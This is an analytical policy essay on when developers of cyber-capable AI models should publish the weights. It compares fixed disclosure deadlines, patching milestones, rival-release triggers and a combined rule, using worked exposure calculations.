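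Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline applied mostly to vendors with the staff to respond. Between 2019 and 2021, almost two thirds of its reports went to Microsoft, Apple and Google itself. Anthropic's reports to open-source projects also carried a 90-day deadline, and by November 2026 maintainers had fixed about one flaw in eight, though some of the reports were less than 90 days old. Anthropic then gave maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that were already overdue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Deadlines speed up organisations that have staff to assign, but they are hard to enforce when thousands of flaws are overdue.

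Project Zero announced in November 2026 that its 90-day deadline would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team made the change because language models help attackers find flaws faster, make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and let attackers build a working exploit almost as soon as a patch is released. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are serious and 45 days otherwise. In June 2025, OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same trend. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default because OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and harder ones, that could take longer to repair.

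The shorter deadlines reflect how briefly people can now keep a flaw secret. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. A rival's release could similarly cut short a closed period for model weights, so a developer that adopted the 90 days would be using a figure set when flaws stayed secret for longer.

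### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

A single software flaw usually has one vendor to repair it, but a model that finds flaws leaves thousands of products to repair, and each fix must then reach users. Willis (2025), who manages security engineering at Project Zero, uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the time between a supplier's fix and its adoption in products that contain the supplier's code. In iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, he says users are safe only once they install the update. Even a single company can be slow to ship a fix. Schoen found that the developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, took an average of 12 days to write a public fix and another 61 to ship it.

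Project Zero set aside its usual deadline when a repair needed many companies. It allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws in computer processors that chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies had to address together. It made only ten exceptions in 2,103 cases. Defending against a dangerous model normally requires many companies to act, so the reason for this exception would usually apply.

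Publishing the weights of a model that can write exploits also helps attackers much more than disclosing an unfixed flaw. Project Zero argues that such a disclosure barely helps them in the short run, because its reports usually describe one part of an attack, and finishing the rest takes skill and work. The model supplies both, for every flaw that is still open. Project Zero had published only 60 unfixed flaws in ten years, whereas a developer that released such a model on a fixed date would expose every flaw still unpatched that day.

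A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the company responsible for the flaw, while a release date for model weights puts pressure on people who had no part in making the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that even vendors warned Project Zero that an abrupt change could push them to fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones, or lead some to stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Volunteers working to a model's release date have even less reason to continue.

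### Three milestones that someone could measure

A fixed release date can arrive before anyone has repaired anything, whereas a milestone measures the protection that justifies the delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying early access to concrete results, such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source components that other software depends on, and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise make the repairs. Commey argues that without records of these results, nobody can distinguish a head start from privileged access that never led to protection.

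For hacking, the measure could be the share of exposed systems that their owners have patched. On the day hosted access begins, an independent group could scan the internet for machines running software with the relevant flaws, draw a random sample and check the same machines every week. If the true share is around 80%, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within four percentage points of it. Such scans are practical, as the count of exposed servers after the Linux flaw of October 2026 showed, though they miss machines behind a firewall. The closest figure to a current value is Verizon's finding that the organisations it surveyed had fully repaired 26% of the flaws known to be under attack. Although this is a share of flaws rather than systems, it suggests that a target of 90% would be very ambitious.

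Many biology laboratories order custom DNA from companies that make it. A defence milestone could be based on the share of these orders that the companies check for dangerous sequences before shipping. Tse and colleagues name mandatory checks as an example of what helps a society withstand misuse of AI, but they don't give the current share. To set a sensible target, a developer would need order counts from the companies, including those that don't check orders.

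A high share of screened orders could also be misleading. If companies that screen handle 95% of orders, an attacker can still use one of the companies that handle the other 5%. A better test would be to send disguised dangerous sequences to every supplier, under official supervision, and count how many accept the order.

For disinformation, the measure could be the share of machine-written posts that a platform's detector catches while wrongly flagging no more than one human post in 1,000. The false-alarm rate has to be fixed because a detector could otherwise catch every machine-written post by flagging everything. The share caught depends on the generator and the kind of text, so there is no single current value. In tests published in 2026, public detectors did badly and the strongest closed language models did very well, but none of these tests measured a detector in daily use on a platform,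 as the milestone would require.

Testers would also have to run the detector on modified copies of the model. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks, hidden signals that identify a model's output, can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models, or compressing the weights. A detector that relied on a watermark might score well during the closed period and fail within days of the weights' release.

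### Milestones that nobody reaches, or that mean little

If nobody is paid to reach a defence milestone, the weights may stay closed permanently. The developer earns money while it waits, and the people who could reach the milestone are often volunteers with a backlog of several years. A company could therefore appear generous by promising to publish the weights once 90% of the repairs are done, knowing that it would never have to.

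One remedy is to make the developer pay for the delay. Until defenders reached the milestone, it could put a fixed share of its income from hosting the model towards repairs, which would fund the people whose work would end the closed period. The payment would have to be in cash, since usage credits don't pay for a maintainer's time.

Organisations can also meet a target without protecting anybody. In 2020 Project Zero began waiting the full 90 days before disclosing a flaw, even if the vendor had patched it sooner, partly out of concern that some vendors had been "papering over the cracks", according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) describes how the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to vendors, also saw "placebo" patches that left flaws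 exploitable. The organisation responded by cutting its usual 120-day disclosure deadline to between 30 and 90 days for flaws that a faulty patch had left open. A milestone for releasing model weights would need a similar safeguard, such as counting a system as patched only after a harmless test attack on it has failed.

Such checks take more work as the number of flaws grows. Project Zero's team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and Help Net Security quotes the team as saying that judging whether each bug is fixed, and whether it qualifies for extra time, is "quickly becoming unmanageable". Project Zero will still record which bugs vendors have fixed, but whether a bug is fixed no longer affects the publication date. The burden would be much lighter for a developer that publishes a few models a year and checks a random sample of systems.

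Tse and colleagues avoid the measurement problem by proposing an overall judgement of society's defences, the model's abilities, the number of people who could misuse it and the settings in which they would run it, with no separate test for each. This probably reflects risk better than any single percentage, but it gives defenders no clear target to work towards, because the decision rests on a committee's overall impression.

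### Waiting for a rival

Under a rule that compares models, a developer publishes its weights only after someone else has released an equal model. The rule doesn't depend on defenders' progress, so slow defenders can't stall a release. But if every developer followed it, no one would ever publish first. In practice somebody does, so the least cautious company determines when all the others can publish.

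It is also easy to choose the wrong comparison. Tse and colleagues propose more testing for models closer to the best closed models and simplified evaluation for those well below them. A model could then get only simplified evaluation even if it were the strongest one anyone could download. Comparing it with existing open models shows what publication would add for attackers, but this depends on good tests, as the widely differing estimates for GLM-5.3 showed.

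### One model under three rules

Suppose a company builds a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. On the first day it opens a hosted version to vetted defenders, who find many flaws and start repairing them. The share of exposed systems without patches halves every three months, so owners have patched half of them after three months and three quarters after six. A rival is four months behind and will publish its weights as soon as it catches up. For simplicity, nothing leaks, and attackers gain nothing from the hosted version.

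The company could publish after three months, or when people can download an equal model, or when owners have patched 90% of the systems.

| Rule | Company publishes | Patched on that day | Attackers first get such a model | Patched on that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Month 3 | 50% | Month 3 | 50% |
| Comparison with other models | Month 4 | 60% | Month 4 | 60% |
| Milestone of 90% | Month 10 | 90% | Month 4, from the rival | 60% |

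The milestone gives less protection than it seems to. Nine in ten systems are safe when the company publishes, but attackers can use the rival's weights from month 4, when 40% of systems are still open to attack. For the next six months the company withholds something that people can get elsewhere, which does more to protect its sales than to prevent attacks.

Releasing on the fixed date, a month before the rival, adds an estimated half a month or so to average exposure. At this rate of repair, a system that is still unpatched stays that way for another 4.3 months on average (three months divided by the natural logarithm of 2). The fixed date leaves 50% of systems unpatched at release, so exposure averaged over all systems, including those patched in time, is 4.3 × 50%, or 2.2 months. Either of the other rules leaves 40% unpatched, for an average of 1.7 months. Publishing on the first day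 would have made it 4.3 months.

If defenders work equally fast under every rule, the fixed date is therefore worse by about two weeks per system. A known deadline might make them faster, and the fixed date would do as well as the other rules if the unpatched share halved every 2.6 months instead of every three, a gain of about 12%. Project Zero saw a much larger improvement, 40%, at one vendor, but that vendor was writing patches, and a hospital that has to install them may not be able to work faster.

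The rival's speed matters more than the choice of rule when the rival is close. This table shows the share of systems patched when attackers first get a model of this strength from anyone:

| Rival publishes in | Date (month 3) | Comparison with other models | Milestone of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Month 4 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Month 12 | 50% | 94% | 90% |

If a rival is two months behind, all three rules give the same protection. If the rival is a year behind, releasing after three months loses most of the benefit of waiting, so a fixed interval suits a developer with close competitors better than one that is far ahead.

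The example makes the milestone look easier to reach than it is, because some owners never install patches. If patching levelled off at 75% of systems, with half of all systems still patched by month 3, the share would be 67% after six months and 73% after ten. It would never reach 90%, so a company that followed the milestone strictly would never publish the weights.

### Combining the rules

A combined rule can use each trigger where the others are weak. For the invented model, it might have four parts:

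1. A minimum of one month, so that outsiders can test the model and then test it again after the developer has changed it.
2. A milestone of 80% of exposed systems patched, after which the developer publishes.
3. A review after six months at the latest. The developer then publishes, or explains in public why it won't and sets a new review date.
4. A reassessment as soon as anyone releases an equally capable open model.

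| Situation | What ends the closed period | Month | Systems patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival four months behind | Reassessment | 4 | 60% |
| Rival a year behind | Milestone, after the review grants one more month | 7 | 80% |
| Rival a year behind, patching levels off at 75% | Review, if it decides to publish | 6 | 67% |
| Rival four months behind, unpatched share halves every month | Milestone | 2.3 | 80% |

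In the original example, the combined rule does no better than waiting for the rival. It helps in the other cases because fast defenders can shorten the wait, and slow ones can't extend it unless someone justifies the extension.

The fourth part calls for a reassessment rather than automatic release because two models with equal scores can differ in how easily people can run or modify them. Attackers lose nothing and defenders lose little during a careful two-week comparison, since both groups already have the rival's weights.

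*Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists other events that should reopen a decision: a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed safeguards, and a failure to deliver promised protection. The first two are reasons for more caution. The third is ambiguous, because the danger remains but waiting isn't reducing it. The reviewer should then ask who was supposed to do the repairs and whether more money or staff would change anything. If they wouldn't, extending the closed period only postpones the same decision.

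Rules that combine fixed dates with milestones have a mixed record in software security. Project Zero's earlier policy gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, with 14 more if they were nearly finished, and then gave users 30 days to install the fix. The team dropped the 14 days because judging which vendors qualified took too much work, and the 30 days because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic still has a combined rule. From January it will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45, and it will agree on a separate timeline with vendors whose software is hard to update, such as systems in critical infrastructure. Owners of those systems would most need extra time before a capable model's weights came out. A review could treat these systems separately, for instance by requiring that the most exposed ones be isolated from the internet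 before publication, even if their patches aren't ready.
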